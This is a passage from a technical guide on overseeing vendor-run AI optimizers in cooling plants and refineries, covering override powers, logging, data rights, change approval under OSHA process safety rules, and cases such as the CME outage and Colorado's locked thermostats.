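| | Ordinary operation | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | n/a | 18.1% (4.4–30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6–38.3%) |
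| Energy saving, adjusted for indoor temperature too (95% interval) | n/a | 11.3% (7.3–15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1–11.9%) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |

The difference between the two controllers' savings was not statistically significant. Much of the saving from reinforcement learning came from keeping the house colder, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

Both controllers planned how much power the heat pump and its backup heater should use, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures, in half-degree steps. The team therefore sent it the controller's planned temperature for the next hour, rounded to the nearest step. The manufacturer's controls then set the amount of heating using the thermostat's sensor, while the researchers' model used a sensor in the return air duct. The thermostat often reached its target early and stopped the heating, so the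 house used less energy than the reinforcement learning controller had planned, and the nightly updates used biased data.

The controller learned some physically absurd values. For example, its estimate of how much the sun warms the house drifted below zero, as if sunshine cooled it. Mulayim and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between planned and actual heating and the lack of deliberate variation in the setpoints likely contributed, but they didn't measure either effect separately. The controller still saved energy, so the study shows that mismatches happen in practice and can plausibly distort a model, but not how much harm they do. It also covers only one house, and the two controllers ran in different winters.

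MPC sent its commands through the same thermostat, but the team had fixed MPC's model in advance, so mismatched data couldn't corrupt the model. If a command is lost, a plant with a fixed model misses one adjustment, but software that keeps learning may also log the command as executed and train on the result. Connection and measurement failures interrupted the reinforcement learning test five times, for about seven days in total.

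Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat to confirm each change, and leaving mismatched actions out of the training data. A plant with a gate can often do better by keeping those actions and replacing the requested setpoint with the executed one in the training data. Discarding every clipped request would remove nearly all the model's evidence about large moves.

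### Secrecy and diagnosis

NAMUR's NE 178 is more restrictive. It lets the sender see only the status of a request, partly to protect the plant's know-how, according to Valve World Expo.

If the site must either execute a request exactly or reject it, the vendor can work out the current setpoint from the request's status, as long as it knows the previous setpoint. It can't do this when the site clips requests to fit its limits, because "accepted with changes" could mean 9.5 °C or 10.5 °C. The site should therefore send the executed value, which reveals little that the vendor can't already guess from the water temperature.

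Hiding the gate's limits from the vendor adds very little protection. An intruder in the vendor's service could use known limits to choose harmful setpoints that would pass, but could also find the example plant's upper limit by trial. Starting from a setpoint of 9.0 °C, the intruder could request 13.0, 11.0, 12.0 and then 12.5 °C. The gate would reject the first request, clip the next two and reject the last, which puts the limit between 12.0 and 12.5 °C. At one request per cycle, this takes about 20 minutes. A vendor that doesn't know the limits will also keep sending requests that fail. An alarm after two rejections in quick succession would protect the plant better.

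Other details deserve more protection. CISA and ASD's ACSC single out network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams and safety information, which stay valuable to attackers for years. They also point out that short-lived readings such as flows and temperatures can persist in a model that a vendor has trained on them. Maintenance status could show an intruder when the plant has the least spare cooling, but the optimizer can't work properly without it. The vendor needs to know, for example, that chiller 2 is unavailable until Thursday, but usually doesn't need the work order.

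A vendor can reasonably use the contract to forbid copying its optimizer. A site that stored every input and output on a five-minute cycle would collect about 105,000 examples a year, perhaps enough to train a passable imitation. But the risk of copying doesn't justify withholding the records, because the site can't investigate a bad setpoint without them. For most faults, the site needs the predictions, active constraints and version number, and the vendor can keep the trained model private.

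The site and the vendor will sometimes have to examine a fault together. Imubit offers remote monitoring that lets people outside the control room run cloud simulations on the plant's production data, and the company says that nothing passes back into the control network. This gives the vendor enough information to diagnose many problems, but plant data leaves the site.

### Logs and legal rights to data

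CISA and ASD's ACSC advise sites to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to identify the AI in the log separately from ordinary users and machines. If the optimizer and a maintenance contractor write to the building management system through a shared account, nobody can later tell which of them sent a particular setpoint.

Storage is no obstacle to keeping a log. At 62 values every five minutes, as in the trials with Trane, the log would grow by about 6.5 million numbers a year. That is about 100 megabytes, allowing 16 bytes per number to leave room for timestamps.

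Those numbers record what the optimizer did, but an investigator would need more to reproduce a decision. Luo and colleagues retrained their model daily, so the investigator would need the model from the right day. Their software also sampled its candidates partly at random, so the log would have to include the candidates or the random numbers used to generate them. The site can ask the vendor to keep the models and this data for an agreed period. The agencies recommend writing audit capabilities into cloud contracts. They consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

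In the European Union, a site also has some rights under the Data Act, which was adopted in 2023 and has mostly applied since September 2025. The Act covers connected products, which would include a chiller that reports its own readings. The user of such a product can obtain the data its use generates, if the data holder can readily provide it. The holder must supply the data free, in a machine-readable format and, where relevant and feasible, in real time. The user can also have the holder send the data to another company, such as a rival vendor. The holder may use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user.

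An outside optimizer may count as a "related service" under the Act if it adds to or adapts what the chiller does, though that depends on the arrangement. The Act's recitals exclude information that a company derives from the data with its own complex algorithms. A site therefore probably has a right to sensor readings and may well have a right to records of executed setpoints, but probably has no right to the optimizer's predictions and confidence estimates. Trade secrets can limit access further. A site that wants the items in the control room table should put them in the contract, whichever country it is in.

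### The CME outage

In November 2025, the exchange operator CME Group had to make a costly decision while another company ran the cooling for its computers. CME's trading systems were in a data center in Aurora, Illinois, that it had sold to CyrusOne in 2016 and leased back. No AI optimizer appears in the published accounts.

Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that, according to CyrusOne, staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded. CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. Carrier Management (2025) gives a similar account based on a confidential report. Fortune (2025) reports that the temperature inside passed 100 °F (38 °C), despite the cold outside.

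CyrusOne first told its clients about emerging problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27, about 12 hours before CME's markets went down, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to switch to it because, based on the information it had, it expected a brief outage. The markets were down for more than 10 hours. Reuters' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME suffers multi-hour disruption* (2025) called it one of CME's longest outages in years.

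None of these reports identifies who supplied the information that led CME to expect a brief outage. CyrusOne is the most likely source, since it ran the cooling and had been sending the notices, but this is an inference. The explanation also favors CME, because being misinformed looks better than being slow to act. Carrier Management describes the recovery plan as complex and reports that CME couldn't keep trading running seamlessly, so the difficulty of switching was probably a factor too.

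A customer in this position could ask for direct readings of the hall temperature and the number of chillers running. It couldn't tell from these when the repair would be finished, and CME may already have had some of them. But the customer could decide in advance to start moving to its backup site if the hall reached a certain temperature with too few chillers running, whatever the latest estimate of the repair time.

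## Who can refuse or stop the optimizer

Another company ran the cooling, so CME could only decide whether to move its trading elsewhere. A site that runs its own plant can also act on the optimizer directly, with options ranging from refusing a single setpoint to ending the contract.

### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks the site's powers by how much of the optimizer's control each one removes. The times are rough estimates for the example plant.

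| Power | Who can use it | How fast | Does it need the vendor? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one setpoint | Local gate or an operator | Seconds for the gate, minutes for a person | No, if the site owns the gate | Request 12.5 °C and confirm that the setpoint doesn't move |
| Tighten a limit | Operator within a set range, engineer beyond it | Minutes | No for a limit in the gate, yes for one in the optimizer | With the setpoint at 11.0 °C, cut the upper limit to 10.0 °C and time the change |
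| Take one variable back | Operator | Minutes | No, if the switch is in the BMS | Hold the supply setpoint by hand and watch what the optimizer does with everything else |
| Leave AI control | Any operator on shift | Seconds to trigger, longer for the plant to settle | No, if the switch is on site | Leave AI control while the vendor's service is unreachable |
| Cut the connection | Network or control engineer, or an operator with a labeled switch | Seconds, once someone is there | No | Disconnect for several days and look for any remaining traffic |
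| End the service | Managers and lawyers | Weeks or months, depending on the contract | Usually, for notice and the return of data | Export the records, suspend the vendor's logins and run on fallback control for a week |

Rejecting a setpoint by hand may have little effect if the optimizer stays in closed loop. Suppose an operator replaces the optimizer's 11.0 °C with 9.0 °C. If the optimizer keeps sending 11.0 °C, the gate will raise the setpoint back to that value in half-degree steps within 20 minutes.

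A tighter limit lasts longer, but its effect depends on where it is set. Imubit's control room screens let operators change the controller's limits and how far it may move at a time, while engineers decide the permitted ranges and which goals take priority. The optimizer can account for these limits when it plans, but they hold only while the vendor's software follows them. A limit in the site's own gate holds even if the software doesn't follow it, though an optimizer that doesn't have the new limit will keep sending requests that the gate rejects. It is best to change the limit in both places. At Google, according to Gamble and Gao, data center staff define the limits that the cloud software uses.

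Taking back one variable may not have the intended effect if the optimizer still controls the others. Suppose the hall is getting warm, so an operator holds the supply setpoint at 8.0 °C while the optimizer still controls the pumps. Colder water carries away more heat per liter, so the optimizer may slow the pumps to save energy, and the hall could stay nearly as warm as before. The operator would have done better to take back the pumps too, or to leave AI control altogether.

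Leaving AI control is the most useful power in an emergency because it stops every outside setpoint at once and starts the fallback rules. The switch belongs in the BMS or the gate, since a button on the vendor's web page may fail in the same outage as the optimizer. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise customers to agree with vendors on when AI features can be turned off, and to keep control of the switch. Staff also need permission to use it without asking first, because a night operator who has to wake a manager will lose time.

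Cutting the connection also stops plant data from leaving and ends any maintenance session the vendor has open, which makes it the right response to a suspected intruder. But an on-premises optimizer can keep running without the internet, so to stop it the site would have to disconnect that computer from the control system. The site may also have a second outside connection, such as a cellular modem that a contractor installed years ago.

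### Approval, supervision and automatic limits

People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely, for arrangements that work differently when nobody is at the desk. If a person must approve each setpoint, the requested changes wait and the plant stays at the last approved value. If a person only supervises and can override, the optimizer keeps changing setpoints with nobody watching. Automatic limits also let it continue, but only within rules that people wrote in advance.

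CISA and ASD's ACSC want a human in the loop for reasons of safety and delay. They argue that people supply context the software lacks and catch some of its errors, and that regular involvement keeps staff in practice for emergencies. For AI that only makes recommendations, they suggest putting them through the site's existing process for approving changes.

Google's experience suggests the opposite, because its advisory system relied on the judgment of data center staff, and those staff asked for it to take direct control. But they objected to the workload, which doesn't show that their checks were worthless.

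If an optimizer proposes a set of values every five minutes, an operator who spends one minute on each set spends 4.8 hours a day approving setpoints. In the trials with Trane, each set held 12 values, so a minute would allow five seconds per value. A service company that watches forty sites from one room would have to review a set every 7.5 seconds.

The plant also responds too slowly for the operator to learn much from each decision. The neural networks in those trials predicted 15 minutes ahead. By the time an operator could compare a prediction with the result, three more sets of values would have arrived.

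In one minute, an operator could notice that the optimizer is warming the water just before a large computing job, or that it is relying on a chiller that has been dismantled. These checks are valuable because the vendor's data may not show the upcoming job or the state of the chiller. In that time, an operator couldn't work out whether 9.5 °C is cheaper than 9.3 °C, or whether last night's retraining damaged the model. Most people would stop looking closely after a few hundred sensible requests in a row.

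A site can get most of the benefit by requiring operator approval only for unusual requests. The example plant's gate could hold any request above 11.0 °C, and any request to warm the water within an hour of a chiller going out of service. If 2% of requests met these conditions, operators would review about six a day. If no operator responds before the next cycle, the gate should discard the request and keep the current setpoint, as long as that setpoint is still within its limits.

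Whether an operator supervising the optimizer can override it in time depends on how quickly things go wrong. In the earlier example of the warming hall, the operator had seven minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and act. Someone sitting at the screen can probably manage that, but someone inspecting a cooling tower may not. With a liquid cooling agent that responds within 10 seconds, even the person at the screen may be too late.

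The agencies' advice is therefore sound for commissioning, unusual requests and any process where a bad setpoint does damage faster than people can react. It is a weak argument for having people approve every setpoint in a slow cooling plant, where automatic limits can check each one and people can concentrate on what the limits don't cover.

### What data center operators would allow

Many operators are less comfortable with AI control than Google's were. For the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked owners and operators which decisions they would leave to an AI system adequately trained on past data.

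| Decision | 2025 (630 responses) | 2026 (613 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze sensor data or alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Plan predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Control equipment, for example by choosing setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Change the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the listed decisions | 6% | 9% |

Chance could explain the small changes between the two years, but the gap between analysis and control is much too large to be chance. Distrust of the sensors doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since over 90% of respondents in 2026 were mostly or very confident in their operational data.

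Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, lists common objections, including loss of control, poor visibility into how the software decides and lack of accountability for the outcome. He expects operators to prefer advisory tools in the short term. Those tools save less energy than direct control, but they let staff build confidence in the software's decisions.

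The survey measures what people say they would allow, but it didn't specify a type of AI, so many of them may have been thinking of something other than a process optimizer. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that reports about consumer chatbots shaped some of the answers. Few organizations have used AI built for data centers. Support for a narrow optimizer with tight limits and a working off switch could well be higher than 31%.

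Records of what operators do would be better evidence. Merck's operators regularly ran their plants without the optimizer in 2022, but Phaidra's figure for those hours doesn't separate repairs from any cases in which operators distrusted the optimizer, so it is little help in judging how readily they would override a bad setpoint.

### Why an operator might hesitate

Money is one reason to leave the optimizer on, although the sums can be small. Suppose the example plant uses 500 kW under its own rules and the optimizer saves 10%. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that is $5 an hour, or $50 over a ten-hour night. If the vendor's fee is 40% of the savings, a night on fallback control costs the vendor $20 and the site $30.

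Outages cost far more. Donnellan and colleagues asked 77 operators about the cost of a significant, serious or severe outage in the past three years, and 71% put it at $100,000 or more. Even if the site bore the whole $50, leaving AI control for the night would pay whenever it had more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a $100,000 outage. (This assumes that fallback control is no riskier than the optimizer on an ordinary night.)

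Monthly reports show the optimizer's savings but not the outages that operators prevent by switching it off. An operator who switches off a healthy optimizer may have to explain the lost savings, while one who leaves a faulty optimizer running can say that the system was in its normal mode. A contract can further discourage overrides if it sets a minimum number of hours under AI control or charges for estimated savings while the optimizer is off. The site should insist that neither term applies when staff override the optimizer for safety.

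The pressure to keep the optimizer running could be much greater in a refinery. Imubit advertises tens of millions of dollars in added margin at a single plant. If that meant $20 million a year, every hour without the optimizer would cost about $2,300. A serious refinery accident would also cost far more than a hot data hall, but the operator sees the hourly loss immediately.

Targets for time under AI control have a similar effect. A 95% target allows the AI to be off for 36 hours in a 30-day month, so a single two-day repair would exceed the limit. After that, every override counts against the team. Imubit's website quotes a process control engineer who says "acceptance and utilization" of its technology have grown. High utilization is a fair sign that a product works, but it can also mean that staff have stopped questioning it or that a manager is watching the number. A site that tracks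 utilization should exclude repairs and safety overrides from the figure.

Thin staffing makes hesitation more likely, especially at night, when one person may be watching everything. According to Uptime Institute (2025), nearly two-thirds of operators had trouble keeping staff, finding qualified candidates, or both. In the 2026 survey, more than half reported trouble hiring. Neither figure is specific to night shifts, but a site that can't fill its jobs will struggle to put an experienced person on every shift.

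Operators also lose the habit of intervening. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may miss a safety problem because the AI missed it, and that they may misread its output and take the wrong action. An operator who has never switched out of AI control during normal operation is unlikely to do it confidently in an emergency. Each operator should therefore do it on a regular schedule, even when nothing is wrong.

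Finally, the operator may not trust the fallback rules. If the site has added chillers or denser servers since anyone last adjusted them, an experienced operator may reasonably prefer an optimizer they doubt to rules that no longer suit the plant. Vigilent, which has sold machine learning for cooling since 2008, told Smolaks that its system defaults to full cooling when the AI controls have a problem and that it has never caused an outage. These are the vendor's own claims. Full cooling wastes electricity for a few hours, but the operator knows what will happen, as long as enough machines are available. A refinery has no fallback this simple, because pushing every unit to its maximum would be dangerous.

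### The locked thermostats in Colorado

Customers can lose the ability to override an outside operator when they most want it, as a 2022 dispute between Xcel Energy and its Colorado customers shows. Xcel ran a voluntary program that let it adjust customers' smart thermostats to ease demand on the grid. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022) reports that customers received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year. They could normally override Xcel's changes, but the company locked the thermostats during "energy emergencies".

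On August 30, with temperatures around 90 °F (32 °C), Xcel declared an energy emergency. The company confirmed that 22,000 customers couldn't change their thermostats for hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. One customer's thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), and some people on social media claimed their homes had reached 88 °F (31 °C). KNSI (2022) attributes the emergency to the heat and the loss of a power plant, and reports that it was the first in Colorado since the program began.

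The equipment apparently worked as Xcel intended. The customers' override had an exception that none of them had experienced before that day, so a test on any earlier day would have shown that the override worked.

An industrial site has engineers, lawyers and its own control system, so it should be much harder to lock out than a household. It can still be locked out if its contract lets an outside company keep control in certain conditions, or if it joins a program that reduces its cooling when the grid is short of power. These conditions are most likely on the hottest days, when the site has the least cooling to spare. The site should find out which modes disable its override, and test the override in those modes too.

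### The Deye inverters

Xcel's customers couldn't stop an outside company from controlling their equipment. In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese manufacturer Deye stopped, and their owners couldn't restart them. The inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that buildings use, displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer.

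It isn't certain that anyone disabled the inverters remotely. Utility Dive cites a Reuters report that someone in China had disabled inverters in the US and elsewhere that November, which appears to be the same incident. Deye denies this. It says in heise online's *Photovoltaics* that the inverters regularly check whether they are authorized, and that a failed check triggered the message without human involvement. Deye also says that the message appeared on only a few inverters, all in the US, and that its contracts with distributors prohibit US sales of models without the required safety certification.

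Other accounts cast doubt on that last claim. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* collects reports from Canada, Panama and Puerto Rico. In a comment, a reader with a house in Costa Rica describes 16 days without power before Deye supplied a code to restart the inverter, though nobody has verified this account. The blog's author also believes that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which would fit a remote shutdown better than a purely local check. But he infers this from a statement by Sol-Ark, a US company whose inverters Deye manufactures.

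The right precaution depends on which explanation is correct. If Deye sent a shutdown signal, blocking the connection would have protected the owners. TechCentral, which carries the Reuters report, notes that utilities typically use firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, so a large plant would be less exposed than a house. If the device's own check shut it down, a firewall might not help, and could even cause a shutdown if the check has to reach the manufacturer's server from time to time.

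A site should therefore ask its vendor whether any software or equipment needs periodic authorization, and how often. A disconnection test has to last longer than that interval, since a system whose license expires after 30 days would pass a test of several days.

The case applies more closely to a plant's equipment than to its optimizer, because fallback control can replace the optimizer. If the chillers stopped because they failed an authorization check, the site would have no fallback.

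### A grid rule on vendor access

CIP-005, a cybersecurity standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), applies to much of the North American power grid. It requires the utilities it covers to be able to identify active remote access by vendors and disable it. Such a rule is meant to address connections like a cloud optimizer's.

Version 7 is in force. In March 2026, the US energy regulator, FERC (2026), approved version 8 as part of a package of 11 standards revised mainly to accommodate virtual machines, which let several software-defined computers share the same hardware. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) says the package takes effect on July 1, 2028, although utilities can adopt it earlier. Ontario's grid operator, IESO, lists the same date for version 8 in its *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026).

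A related standard, CIP-003-9, covers smaller grid facilities. Since April 1, 2026, it has required the owners of systems that NERC classes as low impact to identify vendor remote access and disable it when necessary, according to HSI's *CIP Low Impact [2024]*, from a company that sells compliance training. Owners must also be able to detect known or suspected malicious traffic.

These standards apply to companies such as grid operators, transmission owners and power generators, not to most of the plants that use an outside optimizer. FERC estimates that a companion standard affects 1,673 entities in the US. A refinery with a large power station could have some covered systems, but an ordinary chilled-water plant or data hall would not.

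Any site can still use the rule as a test. A manager can ask the shift team to list every vendor connection currently open, and then to close one without calling the vendor. If the team needs an hour to produce the list, an intruder or a faulty optimizer would have an hour to affect the process before the team found the connection.

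## Who may change the optimizer

A vendor can install a new version of the optimizer as easily as it sends a new setpoint, over the same connection. Different software then chooses the setpoints, but the control room may not notice because the pumps and chillers haven't changed and the screens look the same.

### Six kinds of change

The table shows one reasonable way to divide the approvals at the example plant. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network.

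| Change | Example | Proposes | Approves | Installs | Reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Overnight retraining | Vendor | Site's engineer, or tests the site has agreed to | Vendor | Either party, or an automatic check |
| Objective and prices | Minimize cost instead of energy use | Site's managers | Site's managers and engineers | Vendor for the objective, site for prices | Site's managers |
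| Constraints | Cut the upper setpoint limit from 12 to 10 °C | Operator or engineer | Operator within a set range, engineer beyond it | Site in the gate, vendor in the optimizer | Engineer |
| Sensor mapping | Connect a replacement air sensor | Site's technicians | Site's control engineer | Site and vendor together | Site and vendor together |
| Software | New method of generating candidate setpoints | Vendor | Site's control engineer | Vendor, or the site if the software is on the premises | Site, from a stored copy |
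| Hosting | Move to another cloud company | Vendor | Site's managers and network engineers | Vendor and cloud host | Vendor, perhaps over several weeks |

Changes to sensor mapping can be dangerous, even though they look like clerical work. Suppose someone swaps the status signals of chillers 1 and 2 during a BMS upgrade. While both chillers are running, the mistake has no effect. When a technician later takes chiller 2 out of service, the optimizer receives data showing that chiller 1 is out and plans around the wrong machine. A short test after every mapping change would catch this mistake if someone switched off one machine and checked which signal changed.

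With Imubit's controller, operators edit limits, while engineers edit the permitted ranges and priorities. This lets an operator respond to problems overnight without being able to change the controller's purpose. But Imubit itself updates the objective, constraints and prices on its design platform, so a refinery should specify in writing who must approve changes made there.

Prices are easy to overlook because they are entered as data. At a hypothetical refinery, product A sells for $80 a barrel and product B for $75, but a planner enters $95 for B. The controller shifts 2,000 barrels a day from A to B while staying within every limit. The refinery loses $10,000 a day, even though nobody has changed the code. An alarm on unusually large price changes would be a cheap precaution.

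Changes are harder to reverse when they overlap. Suppose the vendor installs software that uses a new flow sensor, then retrains the model with that sensor's data. If the retrained model behaves badly, the old weights may not work with the new software. The site and vendor should store the weights, software, mapping and limits together under one version number, so they can restore a set that worked.

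### The US process safety rule

Some US plants must follow a legal procedure before they make such changes. The process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes that hold listed hazardous chemicals at or above set quantities, according to eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. With some exceptions, it also covers processes that hold, in one location, at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of certain flammable gases or of liquids that can ignite below 100 °F (38 °C).

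A typical refinery clearly meets this definition. Ordinary data center cooling usually falls outside it. The rule also exempts fuel kept only for a site's own use, unless the fuel is part of another covered process. A large refrigeration plant that uses ammonia could be covered. A change to chilled water that cools a chemical reactor could arguably be covered too, because losing the cooling could affect the process inside.

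Paragraph (l) of the rule requires written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. Before any change, the employer must consider:

- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes it requires to operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who must authorize it.

The employer must also inform and train the affected staff and contractors before the changed part of the process starts up.

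The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. *Compliance Directive for the Process Safety Management Of Highly Hazardous Chemicals standard* (Keith, 2024) reproduces, for use in Alaska, the current enforcement directive from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. In the directive's example, a new gasket that meets the original specification needs no review, but one made of a different material does.

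It isn't clear how this exemption applies to a retrained model. A vendor could write a specification with fixed inputs, fixed output limits and a maximum prediction error, then argue that every new model that meets it is a replacement in kind. The argument is weak because, while a gasket's specification covers nearly everything that matters about the gasket, a short specification for a neural network gives little information about how the network will behave in untested conditions.

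OSHA's guidance suggests that review is needed. Its *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, and its training handout, *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope*, includes changes to controls, interlocks and computerized systems. Neither document is binding, and a program revision normally means rewriting code, which retraining doesn't involve. The directive in Keith is firmer about control systems generally, applying the rule's maintenance requirements to every one that can affect a covered process. An optimizer that sends setpoints to a refinery's DCS clearly can affect the process.

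In the guidance, OSHA accepts that operators need freedom to adjust a process within its established limits, and calls for a review only when they go outside them. The same reasoning should cover an optimizer's individual setpoints, but it doesn't cover replacing the software that chooses them.

The site also has to describe the optimizer. In a letter to an engineering company, OSHA (1992) expected employers to include diagrams, flow charts and written descriptions of control and interlock systems in their safety information. A site can describe the optimizer's inputs, objective and limits. A flow chart cannot show what its weights do, so the most useful part of the description will be a list of what the optimizer is unable to do.

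### Duties of outside contractors

Paragraph (h) covers contractors who do maintenance, repair, major renovation or specialty work on or next to a covered process. The employer must evaluate a contractor's safety record before hiring it, explain the hazards, and check its performance periodically. The contractor must train its staff, make sure they follow the site's safety rules, and tell the employer about any hazards its work creates.

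These duties suit a welder better than a remote software engineer, because much of the paragraph concerns who enters the process area and who gets hurt there, and a vendor's engineer may never visit. But the exemption for incidental services wouldn't clearly excuse the vendor, because it is meant for work that doesn't influence process safety, such as cleaning and laundry. According to the directive in Keith, contract workers who operate a covered process or maintain its equipment need training equivalent to that of the site's own staff. A refinery would be wise to apply this standard to a vendor's engineers who can change a live controller, whether or not an inspector would require it.

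Hiring the vendor may itself require a review. Fairfax (2009), in *Management of Organizational Change*, told OSHA's regional offices that contracting out work can require one if it directly affects a covered process. A staff cut can also require one if it leaves too few operators to follow the existing procedures. If a refinery removes a control room job because the optimizer has reduced the workload, it should therefore review the staffing change as well as the software.

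IEC 62443-2-4, an international standard on the security of industrial control systems, is a better fit for remote work. Among other security capabilities, it requires companies that install and maintain these systems to be able to assign only people, including subcontractors, who know and follow the plant owner's procedures for managing changes and issuing work permits. Under this requirement, a vendor's engineer has to follow the owner's procedures when installing a new version of the optimizer.

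The standard is about security, so a vendor could meet it and still deliver a model that predicts badly. IEC (2023) notes that not every requirement suits every industry and allows "profiles" that select some of them, so a buyer should ask which requirements a vendor's claim covers. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* divides security duties among the plant owner, the product supplier and the service providers. At the end of a system's life, the owner approves the request to retire it, and the maintenance provider removes it and purges sensitive data. A similar arrangement would be sensible for the rest of the optimizer's life, with the vendor doing the work and the site approving it.

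### Why retraining strains plant review

Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, which would produce 365 versions in a year. If two engineers each spent two hours reviewing every version, the reviews would take 1,460 hours, most of one person's working year. If a committee met weekly, six newer versions would exist by the time it approved one.

Record keeping would grow too. The directive in Keith requires a site to keep the record of an equipment change for the life of the process. If every retrained model counted as an equipment change, 20 years of daily retraining would produce 7,300 records, and an engineer would need a long time to find the relevant one.

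Extra staff wouldn't solve the whole problem. An engineer can compare two versions of a program line by line, but two sets of model weights may differ almost everywhere, with no indication of which differences matter. The only practical way to review a new set is to test how the model behaves.

Luo and colleagues' tests, which checked whether the model predicted the effects engineers expected from a changed setting, show how this can work and where it can fail. The overall score was an average of the errors:

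score = average of (|predicted change − expected change| / normal size of the change)

The team used a fixed scale for energy instead of a normal size because weather causes most of the variation in energy use. A lower score is better. Suppose a test covers 30 relationships. Model C has an error of 0.1 on 29 of them and 2.0 on the last, for an average of 0.16, while Model D has an error of 0.2 on all 30, for an average of 0.20. Model C scores better, even though its one large error might be in predicting how warmer supply water affects the hall. A site should therefore set a maximum error for each important relationship as well as for the average.

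A site that compares each version only with the one before it can also miss gradual drift. Suppose that, given the same readings, each night's model chooses a setpoint 0.1 °C warmer than the previous night's. No single change looks alarming, but after 30 nights the setpoint is 3 °C warmer. The site should also compare each new version with a fixed one that an engineer has approved.

### Review every version, freeze the model or approve a class of changes

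Reviewing every version gives people a chance to notice problems that no test covers, such as a week of training data from a disconnected sensor. This works for software, objectives and sensor mapping, which should change rarely. With daily retraining, though, people would soon sign off without a real review, as they would if they had to approve individual setpoints. They would have little to go on except the test results, so their approval would add little safety.

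Freezing the model between reviews makes the workload manageable. The Big West refinery's arrangement with Imubit could support this approach. According to the refining trade magazine PTQ (2025), the controller trains in the cloud through hundreds of thousands of simulations on a model of the plant. The copy that runs the refinery is isolated from that training system, so a new training run can't change the live controller by itself. As part of its continuing support, Imubit meets regularly with the refinery and deals with shifts in the model's performance. The article doesn't cover how often the live model changes or who approves the change.

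A frozen model can become less safe because the plant keeps changing. If a technician recalibrates a sensor or dirt builds up in a chiller, a model that was accurate in March may be wrong by June, even though its paperwork is still in order.

Daily retraining may help less than it seems to. Luo and colleagues retrained their model on all the suitable data collected so far. After three months of five-minute records, one more day adds only about 1% to the data, so the new model probably changes little overnight, even after a sudden change in the plant. Monthly retraining might work almost as well, but the team had no time to test this. A vendor that insists on daily retraining should have evidence that it helps.

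The site can also approve a limited class of changes in advance. OSHA's guidance offers some support for this. It suggests that a checklist reviewed by an authorized person may be enough for a minor change whose effects are well understood, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approval from operations, maintenance and safety staff. Installing versions with no person involved would go further than OSHA describes. At the example plant, which is outside the rule, the vendor could install new weights without asking if:

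- The software, inputs, objective and limits all stay the same.
- The training data leaves out placeholder readings and uses executed setpoints.
- The new model passes every important test individually.
- On the past month's readings, its setpoints stay within 0.5 °C of those from the last model an engineer approved.
- It has spent a day in shadow mode without requesting anything the gate would reject.
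- The previous model stays installed and takes over again if the hall air is more than 1 °C warmer than predicted for three cycles in a row.
- After an automatic reversal, the vendor installs nothing more until an engineer has found the cause.

The site would renew this approval every three months, so that it doesn't become permanent by neglect.

A serious problem with this approach is that tests can catch only the faults someone anticipated. A month of mild weather won't show how a new model behaves on the hottest day of the year. Automatic reversal also acts only after the bad model has been running the plant. Three cycles take 15 minutes, and the hall in the earlier example reached its limit in 16, so reversal can't replace the local gate or the temperature trigger that starts fallback control. Vendors also have a commercial incentive to stretch the class, since describing a software change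 as retraining saves them time.

For a chilled-water plant with a good gate and working fallback rules, approval in advance is still the best of the three options. The tests can run the same way every night, leaving engineers time for the unusual cases. A refinery should generally freeze the model between reviews, because it has more to lose from an untested condition and because letting a covered process take new models automatically would rely on a doubtful reading of the law.

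### A hotel controller that learns every night

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe the most detailed procedure of this kind. Their system runs on a small computer inside a hotel and chooses positions for chilled-water valves every five minutes. Its nightly update has four parts:

1. At 2 a.m., a learning program updates a copy of the controller up to 10,000 times, using that day's records and older ones. This takes about 45 minutes.
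2. A separate program scores the copy on past Sundays that the system has kept out of training.
3. To promote the copy, the system replaces the controller's file in a single step, between two decisions, so the controller never runs on a half-written file.
4. To undo the change, someone copies the old file back.

The scoring checks how far the new controller's choices are from those of the building's existing controls, whether the larger differences go in a physically sensible direction, and how well the controller predicts its own results. These tests are useful, but they don't measure how the building would have responded to the new choices. Testing only on Sundays is also questionable, because a hotel may behave differently on a Wednesday when it is full of business travelers.

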